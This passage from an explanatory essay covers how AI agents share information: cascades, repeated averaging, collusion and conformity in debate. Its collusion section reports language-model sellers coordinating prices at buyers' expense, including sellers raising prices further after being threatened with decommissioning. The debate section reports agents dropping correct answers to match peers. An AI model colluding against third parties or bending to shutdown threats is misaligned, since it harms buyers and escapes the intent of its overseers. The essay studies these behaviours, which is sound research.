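Svensson's limit of one-eighth concerns each agent's own error. An operator that averages the forecasts faces a worse trade-off, because averaging cancels out private errors but not the announcement's error. If 100 agents have private readings that each have a variance of 1, the average of their forecasts has a squared error of only 0.01 without an announcement. If they also receive an announcement as precise as one private reading, agents with no wish to match each other will rightly give it half the weight. Each agent's own error then falls from 1 to 0.5,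 but the error of the average rises from 0.01 to 0.25. If the agents also want to match each other, with *r* at 0.75, the error of the average rises to 0.64.

The operator would want these agents to put about 99% of the weight on their private readings. Morris and Shin derive this rule but call the example simplistic, because real private readings often share errors, which cancel out less completely. If the readings are independent, the operator can avoid the problem by collecting them before publishing anything.

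### Information cascades

Agents' private evidence can go to waste even without an announcement if they see only each other's decisions. Suppose a series of agents decide in turn whether to adopt a new software library, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent runs its own test, which is right two-thirds of the time, and sees the earlier agents' decisions but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent tosses a coin.

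The first agent follows its test. The second agent makes the same choice if its own test agrees, and tosses the coin if it doesn't, because the two results then cancel out. Suppose both adopt the library. The third agent can infer that the first agent's test was favourable, which makes the odds two to one that the library is good. The second adoption is weaker evidence because it may have come from the coin. It had a 5/6 chance if the library is good and a 2/3 chance if it is bad, so it raises the odds only to 2.5 to one. If the third agent's own test is unfavourable, the odds halve to 1.25 to one, which still favours adopting, so the third agent adopts whatever its test shows.

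The third agent's choice therefore gives the fourth no new information, so the fourth faces the same odds and adopts too, as does every agent after it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch named this an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Abhijit Banerjee independently modelled herd behaviour in much the same way. In conformity, an agent moves towards its peers' answer simply because they hold it, whereas every agent in a cascade is making the best use of what it can see.

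With tests of this quality, the first two agents start a correct cascade with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they make opposite choices, which cancel out, and the third agent is in the position of the first. The chance that the cascade is eventually correct is therefore

(5/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 5/7,

or about 71%. An agent with nothing but its own test is right 67% of the time, so later agents gain slightly from watching earlier ones. The loss falls on anyone who relies on the group as a whole. If eleven agents test the library separately and then vote, the majority is right about 88% of the time, and with more agents the figure approaches 100%. In a cascade it stays at 71% however many agents join.

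The vote also looks far more reliable than it is. Eleven agents that decide in turn are unanimous 78% of the time, and more than a quarter of those unanimous votes are wrong. If the eleven agents had tested the library separately, they would rarely all agree, but only about one in 2,000 of their unanimous votes would be wrong.

The harm comes from agents sharing their choices without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a setting where each agent can see the earlier test results. An agent may still act against its own test, but later agents see the result, and enough contrary results will reverse the group's choice. The eleventh agent is then as accurate as a majority vote of eleven independent agents. Agents can use the same channel and send the same number of messages, as long as each message contains evidence instead of a choice. This assumes that agents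 report their results honestly and that the tests fail independently. If every agent runs the same flawed test, sharing results will not reveal the flaw.

Smaller changes also help. If an agent with evenly balanced evidence follows its own test instead of tossing a coin, it loses nothing, and its choice reveals its test result. Cascades then end up correct 80% of the time instead of 71%. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that with a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one. An agent that can choose a number on a fine scale reveals more of what it knows than one that can only adopt or reject.

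The order in which agents speak can matter more than how accurate they are. Suppose the first agent's test is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is right about 67% of the time. The second agent then always defers to the first, as does everyone later, and the group stays at 70%. If the first agent's test is right only 65% of the time, the second agent follows its own test when the two disagree. Later agents then have more information, and the cascade they eventually form is right about 76% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best for the least accurate agents to decide first. They find it hard to see how such an order would arise by itself, but someone designing a team of agents can impose it.

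Cascades break easily because they rest on little evidence. Even after thousands of agents have adopted the library, the only evidence for it is the few choices made before the cascade began. One public test result, slightly weaker than a single agent's own, is enough to make the next agent use its own test again. With tests that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that after 1,000 agents the group is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. If an average of ten public results appear along the way, this rises to 98%. Once a cascade has begun, every agent that has yet to decide benefits from public information. But before the first decision, a weak public signal can make some agents worse off, because it influences the first agent's choice, and that choice then reveals less of what the agent knew.

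The evidence on people is suggestive at best. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments by Deutsch and Gerard in which people were more open to informational influence when they were less certain of their own judgement. They also cite interviews with Iowa farmers, who took nine years on average to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it, and most often gave their neighbours' adoption as the reason. That fits a cascade, but the farmers could also see how well the corn grew in their neighbours' fields, so they may have been responding to direct evidence. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers using another hybrid rose from zero to 60% in two years, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided it tasted worse. The reversal looks like the fragile agreement the model predicts, although nobody can tell how many growers had privately expected it.

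### Counting the same evidence twice

In a cascade, agents pass on too little of their evidence. They can also pass on the same evidence so often that it counts several times. Suppose agents repeatedly replace their own estimate with a weighted average of what they and their neighbours last said. This is DeGroot averaging, after the statistician Morris DeGroot. If *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that agent *i* gives agent *j*, the estimates change by

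*x*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>(*t*).

Three agents, A, B and C, have measured the same quantity with equally good instruments and got 10, 16 and 10. The best estimate is the average, 12. A and C can each talk only to B, and in each round every agent replaces its estimate with the average of its own and those it hears. After one round, B has the best estimate, 12, while A and C each have 13, the average of 10 and 16. In the second round, B averages its 12 with the two 13s and moves to 12.67. With more rounds, all three settle at about 12.57.

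B had the best possible answer, 12, but lost it by continuing to exchange messages. Its own measurement of 16 came back to it through A and C, and B treated it as new information. As a result, B's measurement counts for three-sevenths of the final estimate instead of a third. If each message had listed the original measurements and who made them, B could have stopped at 12 and passed that on to the other two.

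*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) uses the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to allow for repetition. The bias gives well-connected agents more influence than their accuracy justifies. In the paper's model, it also makes opinions on many separate issues line up along a single left-right spectrum, so an agent's opinion on one issue increasingly predicts its opinions on the others.

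Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that under this kind of averaging, everyone's opinion converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to nothing as the group grows. Prominent groups that keep everyone's attention can prevent this convergence.

A team with a central agent fails their test. Suppose one agent talks to everyone and the others talk only to it, again with equal weights. The central agent's initial estimate ends up with 35% of the total weight in a team of eleven, and still has a third in a team of 1,001. If the initial errors are independent and have a variance of 1, the error in the larger team's final estimate has a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.001 for a simple average of all 1,001 estimates. Adding another thousand agents would hardly help, because most of the remaining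 error comes from the central agent's initial estimate.

Golub and Jackson found that how quickly a group approaches consensus is unrelated to whether it converges to the truth. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) shows that when some agents start with no opinion, a network that would otherwise pool everyone's evidence may end up reflecting only a fraction of it.

Adding links can help here. If all eleven agents can talk to each other and give everyone equal weight, each holds the correct average after one round, and further rounds change nothing. This takes 55 links instead of the central agent's ten, and the group's squared error falls from 0.17 to 0.09.

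## Collusion: talk that helps the talkers and harms others

Agents collude when they act together to gain at other people's expense. The two pricing agents in the earlier example did this by agreeing to hold their price at 10, which raised each shop's profit from 50 to 160 and left the buyers worse off. But nothing bound either agent to the agreement. If one had charged 9.99 the next day, it would have taken all 80 buyers and earned about 320. A promise alone doesn't remove that incentive, so the agreement lasts only if cheating leads to a loss later.

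### When a price agreement holds

Suppose the two agents set prices every day and each can see what the other charges. Each charges 10 as long as the other does. If either undercuts, both charge 6 from the next day on, which only covers their costs, so neither makes a profit. The discount factor δ is the value today of a unit of profit tomorrow. Keeping to the agreement is worth 160/(1 − δ) to each agent, while undercutting earns 320 once and nothing afterwards, so each agent keeps to the agreement if δ is at least one half.

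With *n* equal sellers and a total profit of π at the agreed price, each seller gets π/*n* a day, and a seller that undercuts gets all of π once. The agreement holds if

(π/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Adding sellers makes the agreement harder to keep because each seller's share of the collusive profit shrinks while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

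This formula assumes identical products and a price war that wipes out all profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for two sellers whose products differ. If *D* is the profit from undercutting once, *C* the profit from colluding and *P* the profit after the agreement breaks down, the threshold is (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*). The paper proves that this threshold rises with the price the sellers aim for. With identical products, the threshold is the same for every price above cost, up to the monopoly price.

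Impatience is unlikely to stop software from colluding. The discount factor applies to one pricing period, which can be as short as a day, and a firm that values next year's profit at 95% of this year's has a daily discount factor of about 0.9999. That would satisfy the condition for about 7,000 sellers, if they all see every price and respond the next day.

The condition does not depend on messages. When prices are public, talking changes neither the profits nor what the sellers can observe, so if δ is too low, talking cannot sustain a high price among agents that care only about profit. If δ is high enough, charging 10 forever is an equilibrium, but so is charging 9 or 8, or competing from the first day. The sellers have to agree on one price and on how to respond if one of them undercuts it, and messages can help with both.

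### Which messages hold a cartel together

Real cartels discuss both the terms of cooperation and what happens if prices fall too low. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) quotes a document from a European case about wood pulp. According to the document, Finncell, which sold pulp for the Finnish producers, would respect the Spanish firm ENCE's dominance in Spain if ENCE raised its prices elsewhere, but would reconsider if it learned of prices below $360.

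Cooper and Kühn tested which part of such a message matters by having 346 American undergraduates play a two-period pricing game in pairs. The second period represents the future of a long relationship. The table shows a player's payoff for each combination of prices.

| Own price | Period 1: rival Low | Rival Medium | Rival High | Period 2: rival Low | Rival Medium | Rival High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
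| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| High | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

In the first period, a player whose rival chooses High gains 54 by choosing Medium instead of High. In the second period, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose Low, another in which both choose Medium, and another in which both choose High. So the players can sustain High in the first period by threatening to choose Low in the second if anyone cheats, which would lower the cheat's payoff by 90. Threatening Medium would not be enough, because it would lower the cheat's payoff by only 30, less than the 54 gained by cheating.

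Everyone first played ten rounds without communication, with a new partner each time. By the tenth round, 86% chose Low in the first period and 4% chose High. For the next ten rounds, one group still could not communicate. A second could propose first-period prices from a menu, and a third could also propose what to do in the second period, depending on what happened in the first. A fourth could chat freely before the game, and a fifth could also chat between the two periods.

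The menus increased collusion at first, but it soon collapsed, even when players could use the menus to threaten each other. By the last round, only 12% of the players with the longer menu chose High. About half of the pairs with menus failed to agree on prices, because they sent their proposals simultaneously and couldn't revise them. Those who did agree often cheated. Players with the longer menu threatened punishment, but too mildly to make cheating unprofitable.

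Free chat before the game worked better. Almost every pair reached an agreement. Collusion fell for several rounds as players cheated, then recovered until 72% chose High in the last round. Two research assistants coded the messages, and Cooper and Kühn estimated how each kind affected cheating. Receiving an explicit threat to choose Low lowered the probability of cheating by 26 percentage points. Receiving a promise of trustworthy behaviour had no significant effect, which fits Aumann's argument that such promises may be empty. Players who sent threats or promises also cheated less, by 40 and 19 points respectively, but this may only mean that players who planned to cooperate were more likely to write them.

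The pairs that could talk freely had the same options as those with the longer menu, but used them differently. Restricting players to structured messages worked as a way to prevent collusion in this game, even though the menu contained everything a cartel needs in theory. Language models may be better than undergraduates at working out which punishment is severe enough. If so, a menu would protect buyers less from them.

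### Detecting secret discounts

The sellers so far could see each other's prices. Many real discounts are private, and a seller that loses customers can't tell whether a rival cheated or demand fell. If sellers detect cheating only with probability ρ, the threshold that Keppo and colleagues derive becomes

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + ρ(*C* − *P*)).

Messages can change the condition here because they can raise ρ, even if nobody can verify them. Suppose two shops each earn an average of 100 a week at the agreed price and would earn nothing in a price war. Each week is equally likely to be good for both shops or bad for both. If one shop secretly gives discounts, it earns 130 and sells well every week, while the other shop's chance of a good week falls from 50% to 40%.

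If the shops can't communicate, the victim's only evidence of cheating is a bad week, and half of all weeks are bad even when nobody cheats. If the shops start a price war after any bad week, collusion lasts two weeks on average, so its future is worth less than 200 to each shop. A secret discount raises the risk of war by ten percentage points, so the cheat's expected loss is less than 20, while its gain is 30. The threat of a price war therefore fails to deter cheating, however patient the shops are, and it causes price wars between shops that haven't cheated.

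Now suppose both shops announce at the same moment whether they had a good or bad week, and start a war only if their reports differ. Honest shops always agree, because their sales move together. A cheat can no longer predict the other shop's report from its own sales. Its best guess is "bad", which is wrong 40% of the time. With ρ at 0.4, the threshold is 0.43, and the shops can collude forever. Neither has a reason to lie, since a false report would start a war. The reports must be simultaneous, because otherwise a cheat would wait for the other shop's report and copy it.

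Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, study firms that observe neither their rivals' prices nor their sales. They prove that, under certain conditions, cheap talk allows near-perfect collusion, while every equilibrium without it falls short by a definite margin. Spector (2019), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, adds that competitors who exchange unverifiable sales figures can use them to correct unexpected swings in market share without a price war. This can help them even when the true figures become public later. Pricing agents could therefore support collusion by exchanging sales reports, without sending any messages about prices.

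### When talk lets cheats off

More communication could also weaken a cartel. Punishing a cheat hurts the victim too. In Cooper and Kühn's game, both players get 30 in the second period if they carry out the threat to choose Low, and 120 if they forgive and choose High. If they can talk between the periods, they should agree to forgive, which economists call renegotiation. But a player who expects forgiveness will cheat in the first period, getting 114 instead of 60, and still get 120 in the second. In theory, the players therefore won't collude in the first period. Renegotiation would have a less drastic effect in games where the players disagree about which outcome is best after someone cheats.

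Contrary to the theory, the pairs of students who could talk between periods colluded more than any other group, and their collusion never declined. They did forgive more often. In the last five rounds, 75% of cheated players who could talk again still chose High, compared with 39% of those who could talk only at the start. By rounds 15 and 16, cheating on an agreement raised a player's total payoff by 35 on average, yet few players cheated.

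Cooper and Kühn attribute this to scolding. Victims rebuked the cheat in 57% of the conversations after cheating, and the cheats often apologised or made excuses. If people dislike being told off, a second conversation can punish them even though it costs them no money. A pricing agent that pursues only profit has no such reason to cooperate, so the theory may fit such an agent better than it fits students. A language model trained on human conversation may react to rebukes as people do, or it may apologise and cheat again.

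If agents do renegotiate as the theory assumes, making messages expensive can stabilise a cartel. Suppose each conversation in this game costs each player 40, perhaps as the expected fine for meeting. The players talk once and agree to choose Medium in the first period and High in the second, or Medium again in the second if someone cheats in the first. A cheater gains 9 in the first period but loses 30 in the second. A second conversation after cheating could restore High and gain each player 30, but it would cost 40, so they don't hold it, and the threat is credible. Each player ends up with 125, which is 165 less the 40 for talking. They would get 105 if they didn't talk and played Low and then Medium, as most students did without communication.

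Charging 40 for each conversation, or any amount between 30 and 60, therefore raises the first-period price from Low to Medium, compared with free talk. If talk costs less than 30, the players can afford to forgive, and if it costs more than 60, the first conversation isn't worth holding. A small charge on messages between pricing agents could leave buyers worse off than they would be with free communication or none, although Cooper and Kühn's results give reason to doubt that the effect would be so clear-cut in practice.

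### Language-model sellers with and without a channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as sellers. Five sellers and five buyers, all run on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each round, every agent could trade one lot. Sellers could name an asking price and buyers a bid, and the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. If the bid was at least as high as the ask, the two agents traded at the average of their prices.

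In ten sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it before the next round. In another ten sessions, sellers couldn't send messages. The instructions told sellers to maximise their own company's profit and didn't suggest using the messages to fix prices.

Sellers with the channel coordinated more. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's written reasoning, but not the seller's messages, and scored it from 1 (very little coordination) to 4 (a lot). Scores were significantly higher when the sellers could talk. Asking prices from sellers with the channel stayed above $90 on average and moved closer together. Sellers without it asked for more than $90 only in the first ten rounds.

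The scores are less informative than the asking prices. The scoring model gave nearly the same answers when it judged the same rounds ten times, but those answers could still be wrong. A seller that has just read four messages about prices will probably mention them in its reasoning, which may raise its score even if it then ignores them. Sellers with the channel also had to write a plan for each message, so they did more reasoning about the other sellers than the silent ones did.

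The sellers who could talk sold at a higher average price than the silent sellers ($90.52 compared with $87.71) but earned less. Their combined profit over the 30 rounds averaged $451, compared with $613 without talk, probably because they sold far fewer lots. Dividing profit by the average margin gives roughly 43 lots sold with the channel and 79 without it, out of a possible 150. By the same rough estimate, the buyers' combined gain fell from about $980 to about $410, more because of missed trades than higher prices.

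With only ten sessions of each kind, these averages are uncertain. The 95% interval for profit runs from $381 to $521 with the channel and from $385 to $919 without it, and the intervals for trade prices also overlap. The sellers who could talk did better towards the end of the sessions, so a longer relationship might have made their agreement profitable. With five willing buyers and five willing sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would clear this market, and $90 is only the midpoint of that competitive range. The difference between sellers with and without messages is therefore better evidence than how far either group's prices were from $90.

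The sellers moved further in the same direction when the chief executive warned them in a message that they would be decommissioned if they didn't maintain healthy margins. One seller under this pressure told the others, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". The average trade price rose to $96.26, but average profit fell to $378. Harm to buyers therefore doesn't reliably show that the colluding agents gained anything.

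### Collusion without a channel

Sellers can collude without communicating, which is the main objection to blaming communication for collusion. In tacit collusion, they watch each other's prices and respond to them. Keppo and colleagues credit Calvano and colleagues (2020) with showing that this can emerge between two copies of a simple learning program. The program used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each price will eventually earn after each combination of recent prices. The copies learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody told them to cooperate and they couldn't send messages.

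Keppo and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. Their sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each seller saw its own prices, sales and profits for up to the last 100 rounds, along with its rivals' prices, but not the formula that determined demand. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor, either 0.95, to make it patient, or 0, to make it consider only the current round. A run ended when the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each condition had ten runs.

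Two patient sellers settled at an average price of 1.80, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. Two impatient sellers settled at 1.47, and a patient seller and an impatient one settled at 1.62. So sellers could keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages, and prices were higher when sellers were more patient, as the theory predicts.

Hiding a rival's past prices from one of two patient sellers lowered the average price from 1.80 to 1.58, about the same effect as making the sellers impatient. The seller that couldn't see those prices stopped responding to its rival's attempts to raise the price, and the rival learned to undercut it. Removing the message channel leaves this information in place, because each seller's output still reaches the other through public prices.

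Mismatches between programs also hindered collusion. A patient language model never settled on a stable price with a Q-learning program, whether or not that program went on learning. The language model kept its prices steady to signal cooperation, but the other program's prices kept changing. Differences in model size did less to hinder collusion. The 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version took more than twice as long to settle as two equal models, but reached almost the same price, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Keppo and colleagues connect the mismatch result to field data on German petrol stations, where Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised margins only when all the local competitors used them.

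The effect of adding sellers is less reassuring than Keppo and colleagues' summary suggests. They report that five patient sellers ended only 3% above the competitive price, but they measure every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. In their demand formula, adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price, as the last two columns of this table show.

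| Patient sellers | Price they reached | Competitive price for that number | Monopoly price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 |

Three silent sellers reached the full monopoly price. Five never settled on a stable price within 1,000 rounds, but still ended about 15% above the competitive price. The general conclusion holds, since groups of four and five ended much further below the monopoly price than groups of two and three.

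High prices alone don't prove that the sellers were enforcing an agreement, because the sellers may have settled on a high price early and stopped experimenting. The theory requires each seller to believe that undercutting would bring retaliation. The most direct test would be to force one seller to cut its price and see how the other responds. The sellers often mention avoiding price wars in their written reasoning. This is suggestive, but Keppo and colleagues don't claim that the written reasoning shows how the models reached their decisions.

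In a smaller test, copies of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, followed the theory only loosely. Two patient copies settled at a price of 2.31, well above what a monopolist would charge. By the demand formula, each earned only about 7% more than under competition, while buyers paid 57% more. The two patient DeepSeek sellers had earned about 47% more by charging 22% more. Two impatient copies of GPT-5-mini charged 1.05, barely above cost and much less than would have maximised their immediate profit. Prices again fell when the sellers differed, but they stayed much further above the competitive level than with DeepSeek. They averaged 36% above it when one seller was impatient, and 42% above it when one couldn't see the other's prices. However, a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought two patient sellers down to 1.04.

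So communication is not necessary for collusion, at least between two or three similar agents that can see each other's prices. It should matter most where tacit collusion is hard, with many sellers, hidden prices or dissimilar agents. The auction gives this some support, since its five sellers asked for more than $90 throughout only when they could talk. But the two experiments used different markets and models, and neither varied both the number of sellers and whether they could talk, as a test of this prediction would require.

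### Talk inside rival teams

Communication within a group can also hurt its own members if rival groups communicate too. Suppose two teams of three agents compete for a contract worth 120 to each member of the winning team. Each agent pays 1 per unit of its own effort, and a team's chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

If teammates can't coordinate, each considers only its own 120 and ignores how its effort benefits the other two. In equilibrium, each agent puts in 10. The teams have equal chances, so each agent expects 60 from the contract and keeps 50 after costs. If one team's members can talk, and talking leads them to act for the whole team, each raises its effort to 22.5. Each member of the silent team responds by lowering its effort to 7.5. The talking team now wins three times out of four. After costs, its members expect 67.5 each, and the silent team's members expect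 22.5 each.

The silent team can do better by talking too. Every agent then puts in 30, the chances are equal again, and each agent expects only 30. A team is better off with an internal channel whatever the other team does, but when both teams have one, all six agents are worse off than if neither did. This result depends on teammates doing what they agreed, even though each would gain by leaving the effort to the other two, and the channel has no effect if they ignore the agreement.

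A channel between the teams would have the opposite effect. All six agents could agree to put in almost no effort, which would leave each with nearly 60. Little would be lost if the effort was lobbying, but if it was work on a better proposal for the customer awarding the contract, the agreement would be a cartel that harms the customer.

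## Errors, conformity and overload in groups of language-model agents

Agents that share a goal and have no reason to lie can still talk each other into mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from multi-agent debate, in which several language models answer the same question, read each other's answers and then vote.

Du and colleagues proposed the usual version in 2023. Each agent first answers alone and explains its reasoning. Each then receives the other agents' answers and explanations, along with its own, and writes a new answer, which may be the same as before. After one or more rounds of this, the group's answer is the one that most agents give. Du and colleagues reported that debate between copies of one model made its answers more accurate. (The word also refers to an older proposal in which two models argue before a judge. Here there is no judge.)

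A vote among several agents' answers usually beats a single answer, even if the agents never communicate. A fair test of debate therefore compares a vote taken after the debate with a vote on the first answers. If one of three agents is right and the other two share a mistake, the first vote is wrong and debate can only help. If two are right and one is wrong, the first vote is right and debate can only hurt. The value of debate depends on how often each case occurs and on which agents change their answers.

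### Right answers lost in debate

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) made this comparison with teams of three. They used, from strongest to weakest, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each team debated for two rounds on 100 questions each from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The researchers repeated this five times. The table shows how many percentage points each team's accuracy rose or fell compared with a vote on the first answers.

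| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 3 Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
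| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. Many of the changes are too small to mean much, since the standard errors are typically about two points, and the team of three GPT agents was hardly affected. The large losses came from teams with weak members. Debate didn't help even when most of the team was strong, as two GPT agents with one Mistral agent lost a little accuracy on every test. The team with one of each model gained on two of the three tests, so mixing models isn't always harmful.

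Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers. Most agents that started out wrong stayed wrong, and more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two agents agreed with it, and some that kept it in the first round abandoned it in the second.

Agents that communicate can lose more right answers than they gain, even if they are fairly good at telling right from wrong. Suppose a group starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If the agents abandon 10% of the right answers and correct 30% of the wrong ones, they lose eight and gain six. The more accurate the agents are initially, the better they must be at changing only wrong answers for communication to improve their accuracy.

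Wynn and colleagues tried to make the agents more selective by promising a payoff for each correct answer and telling them to maximise it. This did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers that the agents changed to wrong ones, and in many cases the number went up.

### Why the vote does most of the work

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of the benefit of debate comes from voting. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered questions from seven tests. A single copy averaged 72.1%. The best of nine forms of debate reached 73.8%, while a vote on the first answers, without debate, reached 76.9%. With copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

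For Qwen, the whole difference between debate and voting comes from one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and the debate setup that did best overall scored 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods averaged 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, voting is still about two points ahead when the arithmetic test is excluded. These results show that debate adds little to voting, but only some of them show that it does harm.

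Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents treat each other's answers as votes. An agent spreads a total weight *W* over the possible answers. If a share *p* of that weight is on the right answer, the agent gives the right answer with probability *p*. It then reads *m* answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time that answer appears. If every agent is right with probability *p*, about *mp* of the *m* answers will be right, so the agent's expected share after the exchange is

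E[*p*′] = (*Wp* + *mp*) / (*W* + *m*) = *p*.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. In this model, an agent's chance of being right may rise or fall in a particular debate, but on average it stays the same, however many rounds the debate lasts.

A majority vote can still become less accurate when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Suppose five agents each put a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. They then read one another's answers. If all five answers are right, each agent's chance of being right rises to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 30%. The average stays at 60%. But a majority of the five is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 66.7% after one round, because the agents have all read the same answers and moved in the same direction. If discussion made all five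 agree without changing how often each is right, the vote would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

The basic version of the theorem assumes that each agent is as accurate as the average of those it listens to, though Choi and colleagues also prove a version for groups of unequal agents. More importantly, the model assumes that agents only count answers, so a correct proof carries no more weight than a guess. Debate was supposed to help by letting agents check each other's reasons, which the model leaves out, so experiments have to show whether real agents do more than count. In the tests, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts, although it fell on some tasks.

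Choi and colleagues also tested what debate could achieve if agents never gave up a right answer. They froze each answer as soon as it was right, which requires the answer key. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%. So at least one agent often had the right answer at some point and then lost it, or failed to convince the others. Two rules that pull agents towards the previous round's majority, and need no answer key, reached 76.3% at best. That was better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

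### Giving way to the majority

Experiments on conformity try to separate the influence of a majority from the effect of a better argument by controlling what the agent sees. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) counts a change as conformity only if the model answers correctly alone and then adopts the majority's wrong answer. It warns that a low conformity rate can be misleading if the model could barely solve the task alone.

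*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that, across 23 models, one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of a model's correct MMLU answers, and four peers that agreed on the wrong answer reversed 22.8%. The number of peers mattered more than how emphatically any one peer stated its answer. When all the peers agreed, 83.6% of the abandoned answers changed to the option they had named, so the models were adopting the peers' answer and weren't just confused.

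Agreement among peers also affects agents that are already wrong. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), 56.8% of wrong answers changed to the peers' wrong answer when all the peers shared it. When the peers didn't all share the same wrong answer, about 20% changed to a different wrong answer. Agents that start with different mistakes, which might have cancelled out in a vote, can therefore end up making the same one.

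The order in which agents speak can determine whether one agent's mistake spreads to the others. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave one honest agent false information. The other agents adopted its answer in at most 17% of cases when it spoke first, and in 24% to 62% when it spoke last.

Reading peers' reasoning helps agents somewhat. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared agents that reconsidered a disputed question alone with agents that also read their peers' answers and reasoning. The reasoning raised individual accuracy on these questions from 42.2% to 45.9%. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time either way, and the exchange used 57% more tokens. An agent that corrects itself when most of its peers already have the right answer improves its own accuracy without changing the vote.

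*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also used agents that reconsidered alone as a comparison. Three rounds of debate brought limited gains in accuracy and more cases in which every agent gave a wrong answer. Over twelve rounds on questions that the agents had disagreed about, their votes became less independent. A common way to express this is the effective number of independent voters. If *n* agents are right or wrong together with an average correlation of *ρ*, that number is

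*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.5, three agents are worth only 1.5 independent ones.

### More links, fewer errors and more confident ones

In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) arranged seven agents in a ring and varied how many others each agent exchanged reports with, from two to all six. The agents judged 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking website Snopes had checked, of which 252 were false and 196 true. They stopped when they all agreed or after ten rounds.

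In each round, every agent gives a verdict *y*, which is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. A program then combines agent *i*'s verdict with those of its neighbours *j*:

*s*<sub>i</sub> = (*α* *c*<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − *α*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *c*<sub>j</sub>*y*<sub>j</sub>) / (*α* *c*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − *α*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *c*<sub>j</sub>).

If *s* is at least 0.5, the agent's new verdict is "false". The self-weight *α* sets how much the agent's own view counts relative to each neighbour's.

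Suppose *α* is 0.75 and an agent says "false" with a confidence of 0.8, while its neighbours all say "true" with a confidence of 0.9. With two neighbours, *s* is 0.57 and the agent keeps its verdict, but with six, *s* falls to 0.31 and the program changes the verdict. So adding neighbours makes each agent more conformist even if *α* stays the same.

With *α* at 0.75, which usually worked best, the groups had the following results.

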